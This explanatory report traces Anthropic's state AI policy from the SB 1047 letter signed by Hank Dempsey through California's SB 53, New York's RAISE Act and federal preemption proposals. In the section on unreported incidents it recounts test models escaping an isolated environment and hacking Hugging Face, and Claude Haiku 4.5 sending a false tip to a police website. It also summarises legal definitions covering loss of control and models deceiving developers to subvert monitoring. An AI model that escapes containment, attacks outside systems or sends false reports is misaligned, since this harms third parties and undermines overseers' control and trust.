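# Hank Dempsey and Anthropic's state AI policy after SB 1047: SB 53 and federal preemption

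## Hank Dempsey and the path from SB 1047 to SB 53

Hank Dempsey is a California policy specialist who in July 2024 was State and Local Policy Lead at Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models. His public record there consists of one document, a letter he signed on 23 July that year. In it, Anthropic (2024) took a "support if amended" position on SB 1047, meaning it would support the bill only if legislators made the changes it listed. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have put safety duties and legal liability on developers of the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it about two months later. In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, a narrower bill based on disclosure, which Anthropic endorsed and Newsom signed. By then, some members of Congress wanted to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws.

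Dempsey had earlier worked for the California legislature. The Assembly Local Government Committee's *2011-2012 Legislative Summary* (2012) lists him as one of three consultants, the staff who analyse bills for a committee's members. The bills in that summary deal with redevelopment agencies, property tax, water districts and parking requirements, subjects unrelated to AI. He does not appear in the committee's *2011 Legislative Summary* (2011) or *2013 Legislative Summary* (2013), so he probably held the post for less than two years.

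### What SB 1047 would have required

Wiener's bill changed several times. The version that Dempsey's letter addressed, then before the Assembly Appropriations Committee, covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. The developer of such a model first needed a "safety and security protocol", a written plan for finding out whether the model could cause mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and for preventing such harm. The developer's testing had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not cause this harm, and the developer had to consider guidance that state agencies had yet to write.

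A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have helped define those standards and received the plans. If a plan fell short, the state could have sued for large penalties even if nobody had been harmed. Anthropic called this "pre-harm enforcement", and most of its objections related to it. The bill would also have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, protected whistleblowers at developers and their contractors, required cloud providers to check the identity of customers who bought large amounts of computing power, and regulated the pricing of computing and AI models.

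### The letter of 23 July 2024

Anthropic told the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, that AI systems would probably become capable of catastrophic harm in the near future, through misuse in cyberattacks or bioweapons production or through destructive action of their own. It added that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage the risk. Anthropic had no objection to safety plans and had published its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had comparable documents, and 16 companies had promised at a summit in Seoul that May to publish theirs. But Anthropic contested who should decide the content of a plan and when the state could punish a company for a bad one.

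Anthropic's counter-proposal would have required every developer of a model costing more than $100 million to write and publish a plan, but the state would not prescribe its contents. Before harm occurred, the state could act only if a company failed to develop, publish or implement a plan, if it made materially false statements about the plan, or if there were "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety". After a catastrophe, a court deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care would weigh the quality of its plan. A developer whose plan had a defect that contributed to the catastrophe would be more likely to share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

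Anthropic argued for leaving the content of safety plans open because nobody yet knew what a good plan looked like, and it offered its own experience as evidence. Its leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting the Responsible Scaling Policy, and staff still ran into "many ambiguities" the first time they applied it to a product launch. The policy was less than a year old and, by Anthropic's account, the first in the industry. The company argued that state officials with no experience of building such models could easily write the wrong rules, which might then lock in poor practice for years. This evidence comes from one company's experience with one document, and that company has an obvious interest in light regulation, but companies do not usually volunteer that their flagship safety policy was hard to apply.

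Anthropic called the liability clause "the core of the proposal". When a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts do not blame the manufacturer, who has no realistic way of preventing it. Anthropic argued that an AI developer, by contrast, can train a model to refuse destructive requests, and therefore has a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them. The published plans would record what each company had believed reasonable care to be.

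The letter only partly resolves a difficulty with this approach. Anthropic held that best practice was too unsettled for an agency to write down in advance, yet it wanted a developer to share liability when its plan fell short of "best practices or relevant standards". A court would have to decide after the harm what the standard had been, although Anthropic thought a regulator could not define it beforehand. Anthropic argued that practice would settle as companies published plans and learned from them, which is plausible if the first catastrophe comes late enough. Deterrence is also weaker when the harm is very large, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Anthropic thought its approach should also appeal to people who doubted the catastrophic risks, since they could decline to guard against them "at their own peril", though much of that peril would fall on other people.

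The rest of the letter is a long list of proposed edits. Anthropic wanted to drop the Frontier Model Division, the pricing rules and the checks on cloud customers, which it said duplicated federal requirements. It asked for 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours, arguing that the shorter deadline would distract the people dealing with the problem. It wanted whistleblower protection to cover only direct employees, because the bill's reference to contractors seemed to include everyone "from data labelers to food vendors". Where the bill allowed the state to have a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) deleted, Anthropic proposed letting the developer keep a minimal number of copies under high security. It committed to supporting the bill if legislators made all of its changes, but said it "may or may not" do so if they made only some.

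### Partial amendment and Amodei's letter

After the bill was amended, Anthropic (2024) wrote again on 21 August, this time to Newsom. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, signed the letter, which described the new version as "halfway between our suggested version and the original". Together, the two letters show fairly well what the company had won.

| Matter | Bill in July 2024 | Anthropic's request | Bill in late August 2024 |
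|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Division | New agency with a hand in setting standards | Drop it | Gone, with some powers moved to the Government Operations Agency |
| Enforcement before harm | Penalties for an inadequate plan | Only for a missing, unimplemented or misrepresented plan, or an imminent catastrophic risk | Much narrower, though the Attorney General could still seek court orders under the whole bill |
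| The plan's place in liability | No clause of the kind Anthropic wanted | A factor in judging reasonable care | Liability connected to the plan's quality |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | Notice period still too short for Anthropic |
| Checks on cloud customers | Included | Drop them | Still included |
| Whistleblower protection | Extended to contractors | Direct employees, on matters tied to the plan | Still too broad for Anthropic |

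Anthropic had got most of what it wanted on enforcement and liability, the parts it cared about most. Amodei's remaining worry was the audits. Developers would have to hire private auditors, who would check compliance with the whole bill, including its reasonable care language, and the Government Operations Agency could set binding requirements for them. He thought the audits would probably not bring back prescriptive enforcement, but he found the wording ambiguous enough to mention.

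He judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said in the next sentence that Anthropic was not certain of this. He did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. People who cite the letter as an endorsement therefore overstate it a little, though Newsom could hardly have read it as opposition.

Amodei also wanted any frontier AI law, whether SB 1047 or another, to require companies to be open about their safety practices. He warned that if the law stopped there, a company could publish a very weak plan and face only public disapproval, so he wanted lawmakers to add stronger incentives such as liability, insurance requirements or private regulators. He said the rules should impose only burdens that helped prevent catastrophe. He thought prescriptive regulation could make sense later, once best practice was better established, perhaps in "as little as 2-3 years" from August 2024.

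In the letter, Amodei also addressed whether the federal government or the states should regulate AI, a question that would later divide Congress. He accepted that catastrophic risks bear on national security and that the federal government might, in theory, handle them best. But he doubted that Congress would act in time, which he saw as a reason for California to go ahead, drawing on federal technical guidance where it existed. The US Constitution ranks federal law above state law, so Congress can override a state's AI rules, which is called federal preemption. It can do this either by replacing the rules with a national standard or by barring states from enforcing them.

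### The veto and the working group

Anthropic had wanted the standard-setting body removed from SB 1047, but the bill that reached Newsom kept one in another form. It would have created a Board of Frontier Models inside the Government Operations Agency, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of the successor bill. The board would have issued guidance, set auditing standards, and updated by regulation which models the law covered.

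Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to develop a framework for regulating them. The group published its final report in June 2025. Wiener told a hearing on 11 September 2025 that he had put parts of the report into SB 53 and then negotiated further amendments with interested parties, including the governor's administration (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). He also gave much the same reason as Amodei for not waiting for Washington: Congress had never passed even a basic data privacy law, so he was "not holding [his] breath".

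One of the working group's three leaders was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who also served as president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The San Francisco Daily Journal's *Former Justice Cuéllar joins Anthropic as global affairs chief* (2026) reported that he moved to Anthropic in August 2026. He became the company's first Chief Global Affairs Officer, in charge of policy and government relations worldwide. He took the job about fourteen months after the working group's report came out, and no public evidence was found connecting the two, though some readers will see the move as a case of the revolving door.

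### Dempsey and Anthropic's policy staff after 2024

Dempsey does not appear in the transcript of the September 2025 hearing. Emily Pappas of Niemela Pappas and Associates, an outside firm, spoke for Anthropic and registered the company's support in a single line. The chair had limited each side to two full witnesses, and everyone else could give only a name, an organisation and a position. Pappas's appearance does not show who inside Anthropic had worked on the bill.

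Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, but he did not say who drafted it.

Other people appear in the public record after that. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence* (2026) reported in March that Sarah Heck was taking over as head of public policy from Jack Clark, one of the company's founders. By May 2026, Cesar Fernandez was head of US state and local government relations. CalMatters (2026) quoted him under that title at a festival in Sacramento, where he talked about the California tax agency's use of Claude to help answer callers' questions. The company was also dividing the country into regions, and advertised for leads in *Regional State and Local Affairs Lead, Northeast States* and *Regional State and Local Affairs Lead, Western States*, the second based in San Francisco.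 MassINC's *Beauclarine Thomas*, a speaker's biography, describes Thomas as the leader of Anthropic's government affairs in the Northeast and credits her with negotiating amendments to AI safety bills in New York and Connecticut.

Fernandez may be Dempsey's successor, since their titles are so similar, but no public source found confirms this or shows whether or when Dempsey left Anthropic. Nor does any source show Dempsey testifying, giving an interview or negotiating on SB 53 or federal preemption. He may still have worked on either, because policy staff do much of their work in meetings and unsigned drafts. Lobbying filings may yet show more.

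## What SB 53 requires and why Anthropic endorsed it

On 9 July 2025, Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was turning SB 53 into a disclosure law for the largest AI companies. He narrowed the bill on 5 September, Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September, and the Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he presented the law as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework.

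### The duties in the signed law

SB 53, as signed, applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations (a "frontier model"). Most of the duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

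These duties concern catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

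A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using its own models internally. The company decides what to say on each topic, but it must then do what it has said. It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

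Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report contains mainly basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it explains why and keeps the full text for five years.

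A company does not need to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally, because the law does not count internal use as deployment. But large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

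Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not prevent these employees from telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law or a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates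 to anyone who uses it.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and are capped at $1 million per violation. Some press reports give $10 million, which comes from an earlier version of the bill. The state can penalise a missing or deficient document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a company's failure to follow its own framework. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident breaks the law without risking this fine. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the clause covers.

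### The amendments of 5 September 2025

Three days before Anthropic's endorsement, the bill was considerably stricter. According to the staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, made the internal-use assessments confidential, and limited certain kinds of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm. They also removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers.

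The committee's staff wrote that these changes addressed "opposition concerns". No public source found for this report credits Anthropic with any of them except the revenue exemption. Some match what Anthropic had wanted from SB 1047, but that is weak evidence of its influence, since the trade groups opposing SB 53 had their own reasons to want a lighter bill.

### Anthropic's case for the bill

SB 53 requires practices that Anthropic and several competitors had already adopted voluntarily, and Anthropic (2025) centred its argument on this. Testing a model and writing up the results takes time, so a company that skips the work can release sooner. As models become more powerful and competition gets closer, each company has more reason to cut back on this work, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did. A legal duty removes that option, so companies can compete on everything else without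 the more careful ones losing ground.

I think that would be a good argument even if it came from a company with nothing to gain.

Anthropic does gain, because it already published most of this material and the new burden falls mainly on competitors that did not. A weaker point in the argument is that SB 53 makes a company follow its framework but lets it rewrite the framework at any time, if it publishes the change and its reasons. Competition can therefore still weaken the content of safety policies, though more slowly and in public.

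Anthropic also named three areas for improvement. It called the 10^26 threshold an "acceptable starting point" that might miss some powerful models. It wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards. It also wanted regulators to be able to update the rules as the technology changed, although legislators had just removed the Attorney General's power to make some of those updates.

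The law is close to what Dempsey's letter had requested a year earlier, with one large exception.

| Matter | Anthropic's letter, July 2024 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Content of safety plans | Developer decides | Developer decides, but must address ten topics |
| New agency | None | None; existing state offices do the work |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
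| Contractors as whistleblowers | Not covered | Not covered |
| Liability after a catastrophe | Quality of the plan helps decide whether the developer took reasonable care | No such clause; existing law still applies |

SB 53 lacks the liability clause that Anthropic had called the core of its proposal, and Anthropic's endorsement does not mention liability. The law also leaves room for the weak plans that Amodei had warned Newsom about. It may even encourage vague plans, since the state can fine a company for breaking a precise promise but can do little about a vague one. Anthropic could reasonably have decided that a partial law was better than another veto, but it did not make that argument in public.

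### Objections to the law

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless amended. One industry complaint was that the bill singled out large developers when a smaller company's model might be just as dangerous. Newsom had made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047. The legislature partly conceded this in the law's findings, acknowledging that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary. Until then, legislators preferred to spare companies behind the frontier.

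Another objection was that states should not set their own rules at all. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 asking California to accept compliance with federal or European safety commitments in place of its own requirements. SB 53 allows this only for incident reports, and only if the Office of Emergency Services finds a federal standard at least substantially equivalent. Anthropic agreed that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state rules, but replied that AI development would continue whether or not Washington had agreed on them.

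Other critics thought California had given away too much. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) described a law that had lost its safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the lighter approach, arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow and that disclosure at least holds developers to their own commitments. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues on putting SB 53 into practice, argues that governments know too little to write good rules yet and that the law should produce the evidence they need. Cuéllar co-wrote the report before he joined Anthropic. The report's defence of the law depends on SB 53 covering the models and incidents that matter, and events in 2026 have put that in doubt.

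### Models below the compute threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. These figures put much of the company's own work outside the scope of SB 53.

SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a figure for the original run alone would have been incomplete. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) pointed out on LessWrong that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish had clarified that the company's number included reinforcement learning. The company's count and the legal one therefore seem to cover much the same work.

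The law would still partly apply to Anthropic. A developer that has trained even one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer, and a commenter on the same post thought that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models had probably exceeded it. For a model below the threshold, the company would have no legal duty to publish a transparency report, apply its framework or summarise the risks of internal use. The law would encourage, but not require, it to report critical safety incidents. The whistleblower rules would still apply because they refer to general-purpose models of any size.

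Anthropic supported SB 53 by arguing that good practice should not depend on a company's willingness to continue it. For most of Anthropic's 2026 models, good practice apparently does depend on the company's willingness, though Anthropic may well keep publishing the same documents for all its models. A competitor that had never trained a model above the threshold would have no duties under the law.

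The obvious remedy is to lower the computing threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reported that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 because it could burden smaller developers and favour rich ones. That objection is weaker against SB 53, because the law's revenue test would still limit the expensive duties to large companies. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and may propose measures other than computing power, but only the legislature can adopt the changes.

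### Incidents that nobody had to report

The definition of a critical safety incident has four parts:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

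In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that none of these events triggered SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state confirmed the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold, and that Wiener said Newsom should have signed the original bill. The September 2025 amendments are probably part of why the law wasn't triggered, since losing control of a model does not count by itself unless someone is hurt.

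In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. That July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable.

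The tip does not fit any part of the definition. Nobody stole model weights, no one is known to have been hurt, and the false information went to the police instead of being used to subvert Anthropic's controls. Haiku 4.5 may not be a frontier model under the law. The 15-day deadline would not necessarily have helped, because it runs from the day the developer discovers an incident.

An emergency office does not need reports of incidents as minor as a false tip that ended up in a spam folder, but the Hugging Face attack is harder to dismiss. If SB 53 exists to gather evidence before a disaster, near misses are some of the best evidence available, and the public learned of these incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, has since asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. It wants developers to monitor for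 conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

### Enforcement and proposed changes

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. The first public accusation under the law was against OpenAI. In February 2026 Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Because companies write their own frameworks, they can later rely on ambiguities in their own wording.

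We found no public source showing that the Attorney General has sued anyone under SB 53. That could mean companies are complying, the duties are easy to meet, or the state has not looked very hard for violations. Outsiders cannot yet tell which, because the first annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are only due from 1 January 2027.

California is already considering a stricter system. In November 2026 Newsom's administration recommended that the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing during training and deployment, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown and to limit the use of AI to design its own successors, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsom had by then signed SB 813, on organisations that verify AI safety, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.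 The recommendations would restore much of what legislators removed from SB 1047 and SB 53. Amodei had thought prescriptive rules might make sense after two to three years, and the recommendations arrived within that time.

### New York's RAISE Act and other state laws

Anthropic was less supportive of New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, when the state legislature passed it in June 2025. Jack Clark, the co-founder who then led its policy work, said the company had not taken a formal position, but he criticised the bill's broad definitions, its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the possibility of multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations. He thought the fines could endanger smaller companies.

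State Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the bill's sponsors, told TechCrunch that this criticism "misses the mark" because he had designed the bill to exclude small companies. His argument was stronger on this point, since the bill applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. He did not address Clark's complaints about the definitions or the deadline. Anthropic had also objected to the deadline in SB 1047.

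Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The agreed version lowered maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but kept the 72-hour deadline. Anthropic nevertheless welcomed it. Sarah Heck, then its head of external affairs, told The New York Times that laws in two of the largest states should inspire Congress to build on them. Thomas's biography does not describe what her amendments in New York and Connecticut changed. Illinois has since enacted its own frontier AI law, also based on safety frameworks, disclosure and incident reports.

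## Should federal law replace state AI laws? Three positions

While California legislators were still working on SB 53, Congress came close to making any such law unenforceable. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214. Its moratorium would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States could still have enforced general laws that treated AI like other technology, laws that made AI easier to deploy, and criminal laws. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace the state ones.

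Supporters put the moratorium in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes. But a budget bill may contain only provisions that affect federal spending or revenue, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with him, then abandoned it and moved to strike the moratorium entirely. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025. That margin overstates the opposition to preemption, because Cruz and other supporters voted to strike the moratorium once they had lost.

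### The case for a national rule

A company trains a model once and offers it in every state. If California regulates how the company trains or tests the model, people in Ohio use a product regulated by a state where they can't vote. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) included this idea in a June 2026 draft bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Its findings call model development "a matter of national economic significance and international competitiveness" that needs uniform federal oversight. Supporters add that the worst risks, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure, concern national security, where the federal government has the intelligence agencies and classified information.

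The other main argument is about cost. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and although most failed, a small company may need a lawyer to find out which ones passed. Trahan argued for "a single, clear national standard" when she and Obernolte introduced a later bill, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored it, also wanted to avoid "a fifty-state patchwork".

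The cost argument is fairly strong against state laws on hiring software or automated lending, which can affect thousands of businesses, but it is weak against SB 53, which puts most of its duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Frontier laws have also become more similar because New York rewrote its RAISE Act to resemble California's law. The two states still set different deadlines for reporting incidents, but a company can satisfy both by meeting the shorter one.

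Supporters of preemption mostly need Congress, because a court challenge to state laws has become harder to win. They could argue that the Constitution already forbids states from burdening interstate commerce in this way, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms affected were in other states.

### The case for state authority

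Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in May 2025 to oppose the moratorium. They objected mainly that Congress proposed to suspend state protections without replacing them. Blackburn gave a similar reason for abandoning her compromise. Until Congress had passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy, she said, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens".

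Defenders of state authority also argue that states can test rules before they apply to the whole country. The federal proposals of 2026 support this argument. Obernolte and Trahan took much of their vocabulary from SB 53, including its "frontier AI framework" and most of its definition of catastrophic risk. They also changed a part that had worked badly in California, so that developers would have to report loss of control over a model even if nobody was hurt.

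However, a bad rule in a state as important to the industry as California can do national damage before anyone repeals it. Anthropic made almost the same objection to SB 1047. Defenders of state experiments can answer that Congress can override a bad state rule at any time, whereas a ten-year ban would have blocked good and bad rules alike.

### Amodei's essay and the federal transparency standard

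Amodei set out a third position in The New York Times on 5 June 2025, while the moratorium was before the Senate. He accepted the worries about inconsistent state laws and competition with China, but called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" because AI might change the world fundamentally within two years and nobody could plan for ten. He wrote that a moratorium without a federal plan would give the country "the worst of both worlds", since states would be unable to act and would have no national policy to fall back on.

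He proposed a federal transparency standard instead. Developers of the most powerful models would have to publish their policies for testing them and reducing serious risks, and explain what they had done before releasing a model. The leading companies already did much of this voluntarily, but he thought they might become less willing as their models grew more powerful. He thought state laws should meanwhile stick to transparency, and that the federal standard could replace them if Congress adopted it.

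Anthropic set out the details in a proposal that July. It would have covered only large developers, with suggested cut-offs of roughly $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in yearly spending on research or capital. Those developers would have had to publish a safety framework and a system card, a document describing a model's tests and results, and lying about compliance would have been illegal. Anthropic offered the proposal for use at the federal, state or international level. Two months later, it endorsed SB 53, which contained most of the proposal's provisions.

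In 2025, Anthropic was willing to let Congress override state AI laws in exchange for a federal disclosure requirement. With SB 53 in place, the states would have gained little from that trade, because a disclosure-only federal law would mostly have repeated what California already required.

### The executive order, the White House framework and the Colorado case

Republican leaders tried again in late 2025 to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, and again failed. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so he used it to put pressure on the states. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws, and threatened states with laws on that list with the loss of some broadband money. He also asked his advisers to write a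 proposal for Congress.

The White House published that proposal in March 2026. It advised Congress to override state laws that unduly burden AI and to bar states from regulating how companies develop models. It also recommended against creating a new federal regulator. States would keep their general laws, such as those on fraud and child protection. The proposal offered little to anyone who wanted federal safety duties to replace SB 53.

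The Justice Department's best-known action against a state AI law has been in Colorado. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued the state over a 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, and the department intervened on xAI's side. Sources conflict on whether the administration has taken a state to court, probably largely because they differ on whether joining someone else's lawsuit counts. The department argued mainly that Colorado's law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee, so even a clear win would do little to settle whether states may require safety frameworks or incident reports.

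### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Unlike the White House, Obernolte and Trahan offered federal duties along with preemption. They published their text on 4 June 2026 as a discussion draft, to gather comments before introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft required frontier developers to be open about their safety practices and required the large ones to undergo audits by licensed outside organisations. It also protected whistleblowers, including contractors.

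In return, the draft barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development meant what a developer does before releasing a model, such as training it and deciding whether it is safe enough. States could still regulate what happened on or after release, apply their general laws, and let people sue under common law, the law judges have built up through past cases. Both the ban and the audit requirement would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

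Neither side was satisfied with the 269-page draft. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The White House, by contrast, was sceptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

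### Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework

Six days after the draft came out, Anthropic set stricter conditions for preemption. In the Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed duties for developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of SB 53's, so the framework would probably cover many of the Claude models that fall outside California's law. The duties concern biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automation of AI research that could worsen the other three risks.

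A covered developer would publish a safety framework and system cards. At least every six months, it would also publish a report on the overall risk from its models, including risky ones it uses only internally. It would certify each year that it had followed its framework. It would also have to protect its models from theft by outsiders and its own staff, and test those defences.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary published with the framework, explained why disclosure was no longer enough. Earlier that year, Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic expected such abilities to keep growing quickly and concluded that the government needed legal power to stop a dangerous release.

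The largest addition was independent evaluation. Within six months of the law taking effect, each developer would have to engage at least one outside evaluator with no financial stake in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, get access to the most capable models, and publish its own opinion on whether the company had judged the risks correctly. Anthropic recognised that companies might seek out lenient evaluators, and suggested that the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases.

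Nine months earlier Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 without its audit clause and had not asked for the clause to be restored. Those audits would not have started until 2030, so Anthropic was now asking for outside scrutiny much sooner than the dropped clause would have required it. The framework also covers contractors in its whistleblower protections, whereas in Dempsey's 2024 letter the company had wanted to protect only direct employees.

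The change on enforcement is less complete. In 2024 Anthropic had objected to most penalties imposed before harm occurred. It now wanted an agency to be able to act in four situations: when a developer had not published the required documents, when its evaluator was unqualified or not independent, when the evaluator had too little time or access, and when the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. But Anthropic also suggested ways to restrain the agency, such as making it go to court first or forbidding it to act on its own view of the risk. Under the second restriction, an agency that disagreed with a reassuring evaluation could do little if the developer and evaluator had met the other requirements.

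Anthropic said Congress should preempt state law only if it passed a regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, federal law should replace state law only for the functions Congress had taken over, such as testing for catastrophic risk, licensing evaluators and closely related reporting. Courts should resolve doubts in the states' favour, and following the federal rules should not give a company any protection from lawsuits under state law. The summary called this kind of preemption "surgical" and gave child safety and consumer protection as examples of what states would keep.

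The condition is demanding but hard to apply, because Anthropic offered several options for the power to block models and said legislators could start with a lighter one. A law with the lightest option might count as following the framework, even though it would fall well short of its strongest measures.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026 Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill drawn from the wider draft, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill kept the part on frontier AI but left out the draft's sections on jobs, education, research, cybersecurity and whistleblowers.

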